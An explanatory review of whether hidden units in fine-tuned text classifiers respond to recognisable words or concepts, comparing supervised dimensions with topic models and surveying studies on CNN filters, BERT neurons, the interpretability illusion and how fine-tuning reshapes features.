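# Are the features of fine-tuned text networks interpretable and controllable, and how do supervised dimensions compare with topic models?

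## What are hidden units, supervised dimensions and topics?

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories. It might label a film review as positive or negative, or a sentence from a medical report as "current smoker" or "non-smoker". Older classifiers use features (properties of the text) that a person has designed, such as a count of certain words. Neural networks instead learn their features from examples. These features are long lists of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each number should mean.

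Anyone who relies on a fine-tuned text classifier will want to know what its features respond to and whether a person can choose or correct them. Supervised dimensions start from a concept that someone has named and illustrated with examples, whereas topic models find topics from the text alone and people name them afterward.

### Words as vectors

A network computes with numbers, so each word must first be put in numerical form, usually as a word embedding. This is a vector that stands for the word, learned so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Embeddings rely on the distributional hypothesis, that words with similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of *oculist* and *eye-doctor*, which both tend to appear near words like *eye* and *examined*. The program word2vec learns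 embeddings without human labels by training a small classifier to tell a word's real neighbours from randomly drawn words, then keeping the classifier's weights as the embeddings.

The resulting vectors have between 50 and 1,000 coordinates, which Jurafsky and Martin say have no clear interpretation. The seventeenth coordinate for *cat*, for example, is unlikely to measure furriness. The angles between vectors are more informative. The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle, which is the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If every vector has length 1, the cosine equals the dot product.

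### A hidden unit as a ranking of words

A network consists of units, each of which multiplies the numbers in its input by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. With input x, weights w and bias b, the total is z = w·x + b. The examples below use the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A dense layer is a set of units that all receive the whole input. Units in a layer between the input and the final answer are called hidden units, and a unit's output for a given input is its activation. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Neural Networks* describes a classifier with one hidden layer as logistic regression applied to features that the network has learned.

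A unit's incoming weights determine what it responds to. The lecture notes *Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016) give the example of a unit connected by hand to every noun and to no other words, so that it counts nouns. When the input is embeddings, this is harder to see because the weights attach to coordinates instead of words, but the unit still responds more strongly to some words than to others.

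*Supervised Understanding of Word Embeddings* (Yerebakan, Bhatia and Shinagawa, 2020) illustrates this with the words *ball*, *fly* and *bat*. If the three words have the two-coordinate embeddings in the table, each of length 1 up to rounding, *ball* and *fly* have a cosine of 0. *Bat* has a cosine of 0.71 with both, which fits its two meanings, a piece of sports equipment and a flying animal. We can add two hidden units: a sports unit with weights (6, 0) and bias −3, and an animal unit with weights (0, 6) and the same bias. For *bat*, the sports unit computes 6 × 0.71 + 0 × 0.71 − 3 = 1.26, and σ(1.26) is about 0.78.

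| Word | Embedding | Sports unit | Animal unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball | (1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| bat | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| fly | (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The embedding of each word is fixed, so its score is fixed too. One could run a vocabulary of 250,000 words through the sports unit once, save the scores and never need the unit again. Yerebakan and colleagues likewise observe that each word has a single value in their dense layer, and that this value can be computed in advance. A hidden unit placed directly on word embeddings therefore amounts to a ranking of the vocabulary, and a person reads the unit by looking at the words at the top.

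The order in which a unit ranks words depends only on the direction of its weights. The logistic function always rises, so changing the bias moves all the scores up or down together without changing their order. With a bias of 0, the sports unit gives *ball*, *bat* and *fly* about 0.998, 0.986 and 0.5; with a bias of −5, it gives them about 0.73, 0.32 and 0.01. The bias determines how many words count as "on". With a bias of −3, a word scores above one half if it lies within 60 degrees of *ball*. In more dimensions, the unit-length word vectors lie on a sphere, and those that switch a unit on lie in a cap of that sphere.

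Words inside one cap need not have much to do with each other. Take a unit with weights (4.2, 4.2) and bias −3, so that it points straight at *bat*. It scores *bat* at about 0.95 and both *ball* and *fly* at about 0.77, although *ball* and *fly* are at right angles. This is a polysemantic unit in miniature: a hidden unit that responds to several unrelated things. (The word *bat* is polysemous, which is a fact about English. Being polysemantic is a fact about the unit.)

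Real embeddings leave far more room for such surprises. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026), a paper on directions in 300-dimensional embedding space, warns that two directions at a modest angle may have completely different words around them. It therefore compares directions by the overlap between their top 20 words and relies less on the cosine.

The fixed score shows that *bat* has a sporting meaning and an animal meaning, but not which one a given sentence uses, since *bat* scores 0.78 on both units everywhere. The neighbouring words are needed to determine that. If a classifier averages the activations over a text, *bat* and *ball* together score about 0.87 on the sports unit and 0.41 on the animal unit, and *bat* and *fly* give the reverse.

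A word also has no fixed score in a network that mixes words before they reach the unit. The embeddings described so far are static, with one vector per word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes BERT, a network that learns by guessing hidden words from the words on both sides. BERT and its relatives produce contextual embeddings, in which *bat* has a different vector in each sentence. A unit that takes these embeddings as input has no single list of words, so a person has to interpret it from passages.

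A feature can be encoded in a single unit or as a direction across several units, meaning a weighted combination of their activations. An abstract in the publication list of MATS, a research training programme, reports that in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, combinations of units carry many features in the early layers, while some higher-level features seem to have dedicated units in the middle layers.

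### Fine-tuning and the claim of 2020

The sports unit's weights were simply assigned, but in a working network, training sets them, usually in two phases. The lecture slides *Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models and Contextual Embeddings* (2022) define pretraining as learning some representation of meaning from very large amounts of text, and fine-tuning as training that representation further. Here, fine-tuning means either further training a whole pretrained network on one labelled task or training new layers on top of pretrained embeddings.

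Yerebakan and colleagues had the second case in mind. They worked at Siemens on medical text, and one of their tasks was to identify a patient's smoking status from sentences in radiology reports. They wrote that added layers activate on subsets of the vocabulary "that could be treated as topics or dictionaries", and that "there is no explicit control over these features."

The first half of this claim follows partly from geometry. Any unit on word embeddings, even one with random weights, ranks the vocabulary, so it always has top words. Whether those words count as a topic is an empirical question that depends on coherence, which is how well the words belong together as judged by people or a proxy score. Yerebakan and colleagues themselves qualify the claim, saying that in simple dense layers some units are near-duplicates of one another and others activate on very rare words.

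The remark about control is easier to accept, at least for ordinary training. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the labels, regardless of whether a doctor would recognise a unit's word list. If most of the smokers in an archive came from one clinic, a unit that responded to the clinic's name would reduce errors as well as one that responded to *cigarette*, and training would not favour the latter.

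### Supervised dimensions and topics

The remedy proposed in 2020 was to choose a unit's meaning first. A supervised dimension is a linear classifier on word embeddings, trained on keywords that a person has labelled as belonging to a chosen concept or not. The person starts with a few seed words for the concept, such as *smoking*, *smoker* and *tobacco*, and the classifier then gives every other word a probability of belonging with them. The classifier has the same mathematical form as the sports unit, so one can place it in a dense layer as a ready-made unit, with weights learned from the labelled words.

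A topic model is an unsupervised model that describes each document as a mixture of topics. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard example, a topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, and people usually inspect it by reading its most probable words. LDA might describe a chest report as 70% a topic whose top words are *lung* and *effusion* and 30% a topic whose top words are *patient* and *history*. The model learns these topics from which words tend to occur in the same documents, without anyone specifying them in advance.

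Both methods produce a ranked word list, but the lists are not interchangeable because the numbers behind them differ. The probabilities in a topic must add up to 1, so a topic that gives 0.53 to *ball* and 0.44 to *bat* has only 0.03 left for all other words. The sports unit has no such limit. It gives its three words 1.78 in total, and could give each of them 0.99. Yerebakan and colleagues point out that this makes supervised dimensions independent of one another, so adding a new one does not change the order of words in the others. A topic's probabilities also reflect how often the topic would produce each word, which moves common words up the list, while a supervised dimension estimates whether a word belongs to the concept, however rare the word is.

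### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The same two approaches appear in work on large language models, networks trained to predict the next word. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to detect a labelled concept from a network's activations. Researchers collect texts with and without the concept, record the activations on each, and fit the classifier to tell them apart. The course slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025) give the example of probing what a model encodes about its user. A probe closely resembles a supervised dimension, but its input is the network's state partway through a text rather than a word's fixed vector.

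A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labels to reconstruct another network's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Limiting how many features can be active at once is meant to separate the unrelated things that a polysemantic unit combines. People then name each feature by reading the text that activates it, much as they name topics. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as part of the effort to understand models whose internal mechanisms are still largely opaque.

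### What control and interpretability mean

People use "control" for two different abilities. One is to choose a feature before training, which supervised dimensions allow. *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018) did this earlier by tying individual coordinates of a word embedding to word groups from Roget's Thesaurus during training. The coordinate assigned to warfare also took high values for *guerilla* and *insurgency*, which were not in the group, though a few other coordinates made less sense. A concept bottleneck goes further by making the whole classifier predict through a layer of named concepts. It can suffer from label leakage, where a named concept merely restates the label being predicted. For example, a concept called "signs of smoking" doesn't explain a prediction of "smoker" if it only repeats that answer.

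The other ability is to edit a feature after training, for example by cutting the connection between a hidden unit and the output. A chosen feature may still change during fine-tuning. Yerebakan and colleagues let fine-tuning change the weights of the units they had inserted because the classifier performed better that way.

"Interpretable" is just as ambiguous. In the weaker sense, a person can look at what a feature responds to and name it. In the stronger sense, the name must also predict when the feature will fire. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes this distinction by treating the description of a component and the validation of that description as separate steps. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* acknowledges that it stops at the weaker sense. It infers a "technical-vs-sacred" register from a list of 20 words and does not check the label against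 any outside classification of registers.

A name can seem right in the weaker sense and still fail in the stronger one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a commentator's account of the field, describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. The toy sports unit has the same problem. "Sports" is a fair name for a list that starts with *ball* and *bat*, but the unit scores 0.78 on *bat* in an article about caves. Someone who deleted the unit expecting to affect only the sports pages would also change how the classifier treats the caves article.

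## Do hidden units in a trained text network respond to recognisable sets of words?

In small networks trained on labelled text, many hidden units respond to recognisable sets of words, though the words in a set often share a label rather than a topic. In large pretrained networks such as BERT, single units match words and concepts much less well, and a unit's strongest activations can make it look more interpretable than it is.

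### Dense layers on word embeddings

A dense layer applied directly to word embeddings should be the easiest kind to interpret, because each unit gives every word one fixed score. Yerebakan and colleagues noticed near-duplicate units and rare-word units in such layers but don't say how many, so these could be a few units or most of the layer. The word lists they print for three ordinary units of their smoking network have no obvious theme, but three units are too few to tell whether that is typical.

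Ordinary training would plausibly produce both duplicate units and units whose lists include obscure words. It does not penalise two units for doing the same job, since the next layer can add their outputs. The smoking dataset had 3,846 sentences, while the embedding vocabulary had 250,000 words, most of which probably never appeared in those sentences. Training cannot correct the score of a word that never appears. The word's rank depends on where its embedding happens to lie, so an obscure name or a misspelling can top a unit's list without ever having affected a prediction. Ranking only the words that occur in the task's own texts would remove some of these words.

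### Filters that score short phrases

A convolutional network reads short runs of words, or n-grams, instead of single words. Its units are called filters. A filter for three-word phrases has three blocks of weights, one per position, and its score for a phrase is

score = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + w₃·f₃

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the embeddings of the three words and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the blocks. Each block ranks the vocabulary just as a dense unit does, so the filter amounts to three rankings added together. The filter slides along the text and scores every three-word phrase. Max-pooling then keeps the highest of these scores and discards the rest, and the final layer weighs the surviving scores from all the filters to choose a label.

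In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) tested whether each filter detects one family of similar phrases, as was usually thought. They used networks that classified film, electronics and business reviews as positive or negative.

Max-pooling selects the highest-scoring phrase for each filter, even when a review contains nothing the filter responds to. Jacovi and colleagues therefore set a cut-off for each filter. They identified the label the filter pushed towards and found the lowest score above which the network's prediction matched that label at least 75% of the time. On the film reviews, setting every lower score to zero removed roughly 44% of the phrases that max-pooling had selected (the paper's introduction says 40%), and accuracy rose slightly. For one filter the cut-off removed 99.99% of the activations, so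 the phrases behind them would have been almost useless for working out what the filter detects.

The phrases above the cut-off did not always form one family either. In a filter trained on Yelp reviews, 83% of them resembled "was super intriguing" or "am so grateful". The other 17% began with "go wrong", which reviewers use as praise in "can't go wrong". This filter is a polysemantic unit in a working classifier. Its two kinds of phrase have little in common as language, but both indicate a positive review, and a network that only has to tell positive from negative does not need to separate them. Jacovi and colleagues say that filters often behave this way, but do not say what proportion do.

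Filters also respond to words by lowering their scores. The table shows how one filter from the electronics network scores three phrases.

| Phrase | First word | Second word | Third word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is extremely useful | 2.30 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.50 |
| is not useful | 2.30 | −3.40 | 3.96 | 2.86 |
| is extremely limited | 2.30 | 3.24 | −2.80 | 2.74 |

*Useful* contributes 3.96 in each of the first two phrases, but *not* cancels most of it. A list of the filter's top phrases would show the praise but omit the words that suppress it, even though the filter responds to both.

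Reading each position separately can also mislead, because the top words may never occur together. In another filter from the same network, the top words for the three positions are *saves*, *delight* and *invaluable*. Together they would score 9.0, but the best phrase that actually occurs, "still working perfect", scores 6.42. Across all the filters in that network, the best real phrase scores on average 30% less than the best possible combination. The same filter's first-position list also includes *crt*, *mics* and *beginner*. Jacovi and colleagues explain that a word like *crt* rarely appears beside other high-scoring words, so pooling rarely keeps its phrases and its score is essentially random. That may well be why dense units sometimes have rare words at the top too.

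### When context changes a word's score

A filter processes only a few words at a time. A recurrent network processes text in order, and its units receive their previous activations along with each new word, so a word's effect depends on everything before it.

Suppose the sports unit from earlier also receives the animal unit's activation from the previous word, with a weight of −4. *Bat* on its own still scores 0.78 on the sports unit. After *ball*, which hardly activates the animal unit, it scores σ(1.26 − 0.19), or about 0.74. After *fly*, it scores σ(1.26 − 3.81), or about 0.07. The score for *bat* now depends on the word before it, even though its embedding has not changed.

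The LSTM, a widely used recurrent design, adds gates that control how much earlier information carries forward, and a bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions. Transformers such as BERT and GPT-2 use a step called attention to mix the vectors of different words at every layer. In all of these networks, one can still feed in one word at a time and record the activations, but this only shows how a unit responds to a word in isolation, and units usually process words in context.

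Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, avoided this problem by describing units in terms of whole inputs. Their text model performed natural language inference, classifying whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. A bidirectional LSTM encoded the sentences, and they examined the 1,024 units in the model's last hidden layer.

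For each unit that activated on at least 5% of 10,000 sentence pairs, a program searched for a logical formula that was true of the same pairs. It started with simple conditions: a certain common word or part of speech appears in the premise or the hypothesis, or the two sentences share more than a given fraction of their words. It then joined the most promising conditions with AND, OR and NOT, and could also widen a condition about a word so that it covered the word's five nearest neighbours in embedding space. The program scored each formula by intersection over union, which is the number of pairs where the unit is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. If a unit is active on 1,000 pairs, a formula is true of 800, and both hold for 300, the score is 300/1,500, or 0.2.

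Several of the resulting formulas are easy to understand. One unit activates when *sitting*, *eating* or *sleeping* appears in the hypothesis and *sits* does not appear in the premise. Another activates mainly when the premise mentions a man and the hypothesis does not. Both push the model towards "contradiction". A third activates when the premise and hypothesis share most of their words, and pushes the model towards "implies". These are shortcuts. For example, a hypothesis about someone sleeping is often a contradiction in this dataset, whatever the premise.

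However, the formulas for these three units fit only loosely, with scores between 0.12 and 0.24. A fourth unit scores much higher, at 0.586, but Mu and Andreas label it "unclear". Its formula requires that the premise contain a noun and that the hypothesis not contain *sleeping*, *alone* or *nobody*, which must be true of a large share of all the pairs. A unit that is active most of the time can therefore score well with an almost uninformative formula.

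Mu and Andreas also compared each unit's score with the model's accuracy on the pairs where the unit was active. The correlation was −0.60, so the model did worse where its more readable units were active. In an image classifier the correlation was positive, at 0.31. They think a unit that a simple rule about words can summarise is probably relying on a shortcut. The result depends on the rules the program could find, which covered only words, parts of speech and overlap, so a unit that tracked something subtler would have counted as poorly explained. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that readable units are good ones, though finding a readable shortcut is useful to someone who wants to correct a network.

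Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units in the image classifier by hand and judged that 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things. They give no such figure for the text model.

### Single units in BERT and GPT-2

The match between units and words is weaker in pretrained transformers. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) used a method from image research. They adjusted a random input vector step by step to raise the activation of one unit, without requiring the vector to match any real word. They did this for 924 units, a tenth of those in each of BERT's 12 layers, and compared the resulting vectors with BERT's vocabulary.

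The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each unit averaged 1.28, about 3% as much. The optimised vectors also did not resemble words, with an average cosine of 0.124 to the nearest word. For comparison, *sofa* has a cosine of 0.67 with *couch* and 0.15 with *unit*. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single units do not represent clear-cut symbols such as words.

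The cosines support that conclusion. If 30,000 words pointed in random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the nearest one to any given vector would have a cosine of about 0.15 with it. BERT's words are not spread that evenly, so this is only a rough guide, but 0.124 looks like no resemblance. The 3% figure seems to be weaker evidence, because a unit could separate medical words from all others while using only a small part of its range. The experiment also fed BERT one word at a time, so it does not rule out units that respond to a recognisable kind of sentence.

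Baeumel and colleagues then optimised inputs for groups of units that a given word activates strongly. They report that producing a vector close in meaning to a word seems to take 250 to 450 units together.

The evidence from hidden units' outgoing weights is more encouraging. In a transformer's feed-forward layers, these weights determine what each unit adds to the word's vector. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, studied these weights in two models that predict the next word. If v is a unit's outgoing weight vector, m its activation and e the embedding of a possible next word, the unit multiplies that word's probability by exp(m × e·v), before the model rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

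The product e·v does not depend on the text, so each unit has a fixed ranking of the vocabulary. The ranking shows which words the unit makes more likely, not which words activate it. If e·v is 2 for *coffee* and 0 for *carburettor*, a unit with an activation of 0.5 multiplies the probability of *coffee* by about 2.7 and leaves that of *carburettor* unchanged. With an activation of 0, it changes neither.

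Geva and colleagues took ten random units from each layer and showed graduate students in language processing the 30 words or word pieces ranked highest for each unit. The students noted any pattern shared by at least four of these words or pieces. One GPT-2 unit promoted *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea*, *soda*, *burgers*, *bar* and *sushi*. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, 55.1% of the top words belonged to a pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%.

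The units clearly did better than chance, but in GPT-2 most of the top words fitted no pattern. The students probably missed some patterns, since they had no context and certain patterns required specialist knowledge (villages in Europe near rivers, for example). But the scores for random vectors show how readily people find a theme in any list of 30 words.

Geva and colleagues used these rankings to choose ten units in GPT-2, and strengthening those units' contributions reduced the toxicity of the model's text by almost half. But a unit that promotes *coffee* may activate on phrases like "she poured herself a cup of", which don't contain the word. A list of the words a unit promotes therefore doesn't establish what the unit responds to. Such lists are also less directly relevant to a classifier, which outputs a label instead of a next word.

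### The interpretability illusion

The most common way to name a unit in a context-dependent network is to run many sentences through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this method can be badly misleading.

One study ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT without fine-tuning it and recorded the final-layer vector for each whole sentence. The sentences came from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a general sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. On the Quora questions, unit 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In the novels, its top sentences showed characters taking out objects such as a business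 card or a walkie-talkie. Each set looks like good evidence that the unit has a simple meaning, but the three meanings are unrelated.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were top activations or random picks. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of the 25 units (80%), but for only 14% of the random sets. However, the annotators found patterns about as often (82%) for 33 random directions, each an arbitrary weighted combination of all the units.

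The result for random directions is the most damaging in the study. A random direction in BERT is no more likely to carry a learned concept than a dense unit with random weights. If its top sentences look just as meaningful as a trained unit's, then a readable set of top sentences is almost no evidence that a unit has learned to detect what they share.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each dataset. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the ten furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Third, people read too much into the sentences. One annotator reported a pattern in 56% of cases, and another averaged 1.6 patterns per case.

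To look beyond the extremes, they also sorted each dataset's sentences into five equal bands by a unit's activation and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common words rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of the unit–word pairs showed a steady trend, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four datasets, but that is far more than expected by chance, so BERT seems to have some directions that keep their meaning across datasets. Many of the words with the most such trends were ordinary ones such as *can*, *is* and *was*, which suggests that these directions have more to do with grammar or style than with topics.

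It is less clear how far this applies to a fine-tuned classifier. BERT had not been trained on any labelled task in these experiments, and fine-tuning could give its units more consistent meanings. A classifier may also be used on only one kind of text. If a unit tracks smoking consistently in radiology reports, its response to Quora questions may not matter to a radiologist. It becomes a problem if the texts change, for example if a hospital starts using the classifier on nurses' notes and assumes that the names given to its units still apply.

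### Testing an explanation beyond the top examples

If a unit detects days of the week, it should activate on all of them and on little else. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) developed a test based on this and applied it to explanations that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 units of the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL.

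Each explanation already had a score, which was the correlation between the unit's real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the explanation. The predictions covered ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 explanations that scored at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of the units reached. For each one, they collected sentences containing words that fitted the explanation. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the unit and checked whether that text fitted the explanation.

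On average, the units activated on 64% of the words that fitted their explanations (the precision), and only 50% of the text that activated them fitted the explanation (the recall). The unit for "days of the week" activated on *Wednesday* but not on *Thursday*, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the results of the new test, so they did not help to identify the better explanations.

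A poor explanation can earn a high score, as an example from the paper shows. Suppose a unit activates only on "2000", but its explanation says "2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. Their test therefore covers a much wider range than the top ten sentences, but it treats weak and strong activations as equal, which may make it too strict on recall. Jacovi and colleagues found that a text classifier could ignore many weak activations without losing accuracy, so a unit that responds strongly to weekdays and weakly to Philadelphia might do no harm. A fuller test would record how well the explanation holds at each level of activation, as the BERT study did for single words, using five bands.

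In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether the units had the effects that their explanations implied. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If a group of units carries the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tried swaps of this kind for numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, units chosen by their GPT-4 explanations did no better than units chosen at random. They did do better on numbers, but their advantage was small compared with that of units chosen because their activations best tracked the relevant words.

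That simpler method did well. In the first layer, the 20% of units that tracked the words best accounted for 80% of the effect, but that 20% was still hundreds of units. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single unit had the expected result. The concepts were therefore spread over many units in the network, which agrees with Baeumel and colleagues, who needed hundreds of units to recover a word from BERT.

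### A news classifier in 2025

None of the transformer studies looked at a network fine-tuned to classify text. In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) trained an LSTM to classify news stories as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech, with 90% accuracy, and examined the 64 units of its last dense layer individually.

To name a unit, the researchers collected the test stories that brought it to at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that left it at or below 20%. They extracted the words that stood out in the first group but not in the second, and matched them to nouns in WordNet, a dictionary that organises words by meaning. Eleven units never activated or produced no usable nouns. For each of the other 53, GPT-4 wrote 20 new sentences that contained the unit's concepts and 20 that did not. A name passed if at least 80% of the matching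 sentences strongly activated the unit in one half of the sentences, and then again in the other half.

Twenty-five units passed both rounds, and for 23 of them the difference between matching and non-matching sentences was statistically significant. That is 39% of the layer, a respectable share given that the names had to hold up on new sentences. The names themselves are repetitive, though. Grouped by the news section they suggest, they look like this:

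| Words in the names | Likely section | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad | World | 7 |
| league, game, activity, association | Sports | 7 |
| software, code, internet, space | Sci/Tech | 8 |
| company, institution | Business | 3 |

Seven units share nearly the same three place names. They look like the near-duplicates that Yerebakan and colleagues described in 2020 without a count. The names also follow the four labels so closely that many of the units may be detecting the label itself. A unit named "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad" might respond to those places or to any foreign news. The test only required the non-matching sentences to lack the named concepts, so they didn't have to include other foreign news. Sentences about a French election would help distinguish the two possibilities. If they activated the unit as strongly as sentences about Baghdad, "world news" would be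 a better name, and the unit would add little information beyond the classifier's output.

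## What does fine-tuning change in the features?

Fine-tuning seems mostly to work with features the network already learned in pretraining. It strengthens the ones that help predict the labels, and these come to dominate the upper layers. Researchers have also found features that appear only after fine-tuning, though many of the apparent cases are artefacts of the method.

Suppose a pretrained network has a rather vague sports unit, with weights (5, 3) and bias −3 on the two-coordinate embeddings used earlier. It scores *ball* at 0.88 and *fly* at 0.50. Fine-tuning on sports news could reweight the unit, leaving it unchanged but giving its activation more influence on the final answer. It could sharpen the unit by changing its weights to (6, 0), so that *ball* scores 0.95 and *fly* only 0.05. Or it could create a feature, a response to something that nothing in the pretrained network tracked,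 such as one sports editor's favorite phrases.

If fine-tuning only reweights the pretrained model's features, their existing names remain valid, and we only need to find out which features the classifier uses. If it sharpens those features, the old names are a good first guess but still need checking. If it creates features, anyone relying on a list of the pretrained model's features will miss the new ones, possibly including the shortcut they most need to find.

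The distinction between sharpening a feature and creating one is unclear. The direction (6, 0) exists in the embeddings whether or not any unit responds to it, so a unit that newly responds to it is arguably detecting a feature that already existed.

### BERT before and after

In *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021) compared three versions of BERT: one with random weights above the word embeddings, the ordinary pretrained one, and one fine-tuned to classify tweets as positive or negative. They used 82 million sentences from books, Wikipedia, tweets, film reviews and news. For each of the 9,216 units, they kept the 10,000 sentences with the highest average activation and measured how unevenly these split between positive and negative.

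In the random network, a unit's selectivity did not depend on its layer. In pretrained BERT, deeper units were more selective for both sentiment and parts of speech. Fine-tuning made the deeper units even more selective for sentiment, while units near the input remained insensitive to it.

Pretrained BERT already had units that fine-tuning could build on. For one unit in its seventh layer, 80.2% of the top sentences were positive tweets, although their most frequent words included *chapter* as well as *love* and *good*. This suggests that fine-tuning sharpens existing units rather than creating new ones. But Oba and colleagues compared whole populations of units rather than following individual ones, so a unit that is selective after fine-tuning may have tracked something different before. They also measured sentiment with tweets from the collection they used for fine-tuning, and BERT's units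 may look more selective on tweets it has already trained on.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues looked at groups of words instead of single units in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022). They ran a task's training sentences through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each layer, they sorted the vectors of the word occurrences into 600 clusters. They counted two clusters as the same if at least 95% of their words matched. The models were BERT, its multilingual relative XLM-RoBERTa, and ALBERT, a compact relative that reuses its weights in every layer. The tasks were sentiment in film reviews, hate speech detection and natural language inference.

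Fine-tuning apparently reorganises the upper layers around the task's labels. Many clusters in the lower layers survived fine-tuning, but almost none in the top layers did. Clusters that matched a part of speech, such as past-tense verbs, appeared throughout pretrained BERT. After fine-tuning on sentiment, they made up less than 5% of the clusters in the final layers. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, the highest share of matching clusters in any layer rose from 23% to about 84%.

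Fine-tuning for sentiment reorganised the features around positive and negative. Durrani and colleagues called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its word occurrences came from sentences labelled positive, and defined negative clusters in the same way. They found no such clusters in the pretrained models and many in the last layers of the fine-tuned ones. In ALBERT, these clusters first appeared at the third layer, perhaps because shared weights make it harder to keep general knowledge of language separate from the task.

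Fine-tuning can create new clusters by stretching an existing feature, without adding a new one. For example, a word's vector might have one coordinate for subject, 0 for *plot* and 4 for *music*, and another for sentiment, +0.5 in a positive review and −0.5 in a negative one. The squared distance between *plot* in a positive review and *plot* in a negative one is 1. Between *plot* and *music*, both in positive reviews, it is 16, so a clustering program groups the words by subject. If fine-tuning multiplies the sentiment coordinate by ten, the first distance becomes 100 while the second stays at 16, and the program finds two new clusters, grouped by sentiment, even though the network has gained no new coordinate. The positive unit in pretrained BERT suggests that the network already represented some sentiment before fine-tuning.

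The label clusters also seem to affect the predictions. Durrani and colleagues put single words from the most strongly polarised clusters at the start of test sentences. In BERT's sentiment classifier, this reversed the prediction 41% to 45% of the time. In ALBERT's hate speech classifier, words from the toxic clusters caused up to 91.5% of harmless sentences to be labelled toxic, but words from the non-toxic clusters never caused a toxic sentence to be labelled harmless. This asymmetry makes sense because a slur can make a sentence hateful, and adding a polite word doesn't change that. The rate for randomly chosen words would make these figures easier to interpret, because putting almost any word at the start of a sentence changes some classifiers' predictions.

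No such clusters appeared for natural language inference. Durrani and colleagues suspect that groups of words cannot capture a task that depends on how two sentences relate. This fits the units Mu and Andreas described, whose formulas had to specify whether a word like *sleeping* was in the premise or the hypothesis. A method that only groups words can therefore miss a feature that is closely tied to a label.

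### New layers on fixed embeddings

In the other form of fine-tuning, the embeddings stay fixed and training changes only the new layers. Ager's doctoral thesis, *Disentangling Low-Dimensional Vector Space Representations of Text Documents* (2021), examined networks of this kind, but with embeddings of whole documents instead of words. For each common word, Ager trained a linear classifier to separate the documents that contain it from those that don't. The classifier's weights give a direction, and a document's position along it indicates how strongly the document has the property associated with the word, such as how scary a film is. Ager then trained a network with one hidden layer to classify the documents, searched the hidden layer for directions in the same way, and compared the two sets of directions.

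The networks tended to select and refine properties that were already in the embedding. Ager also tested how useful the features were by giving them to a decision tree limited to three successive splits. The table shows the tree's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Source of the features | Films | Places | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document embedding | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Network trained on that embedding | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
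| Network trained on weighted word counts | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The scores in the second row are not clearly higher than those in the first, although they should be if training had created useful features. The scores give little support even to the claim that the network refines features. However, Ager fixed some settings to allow comparison, so small differences mean little.

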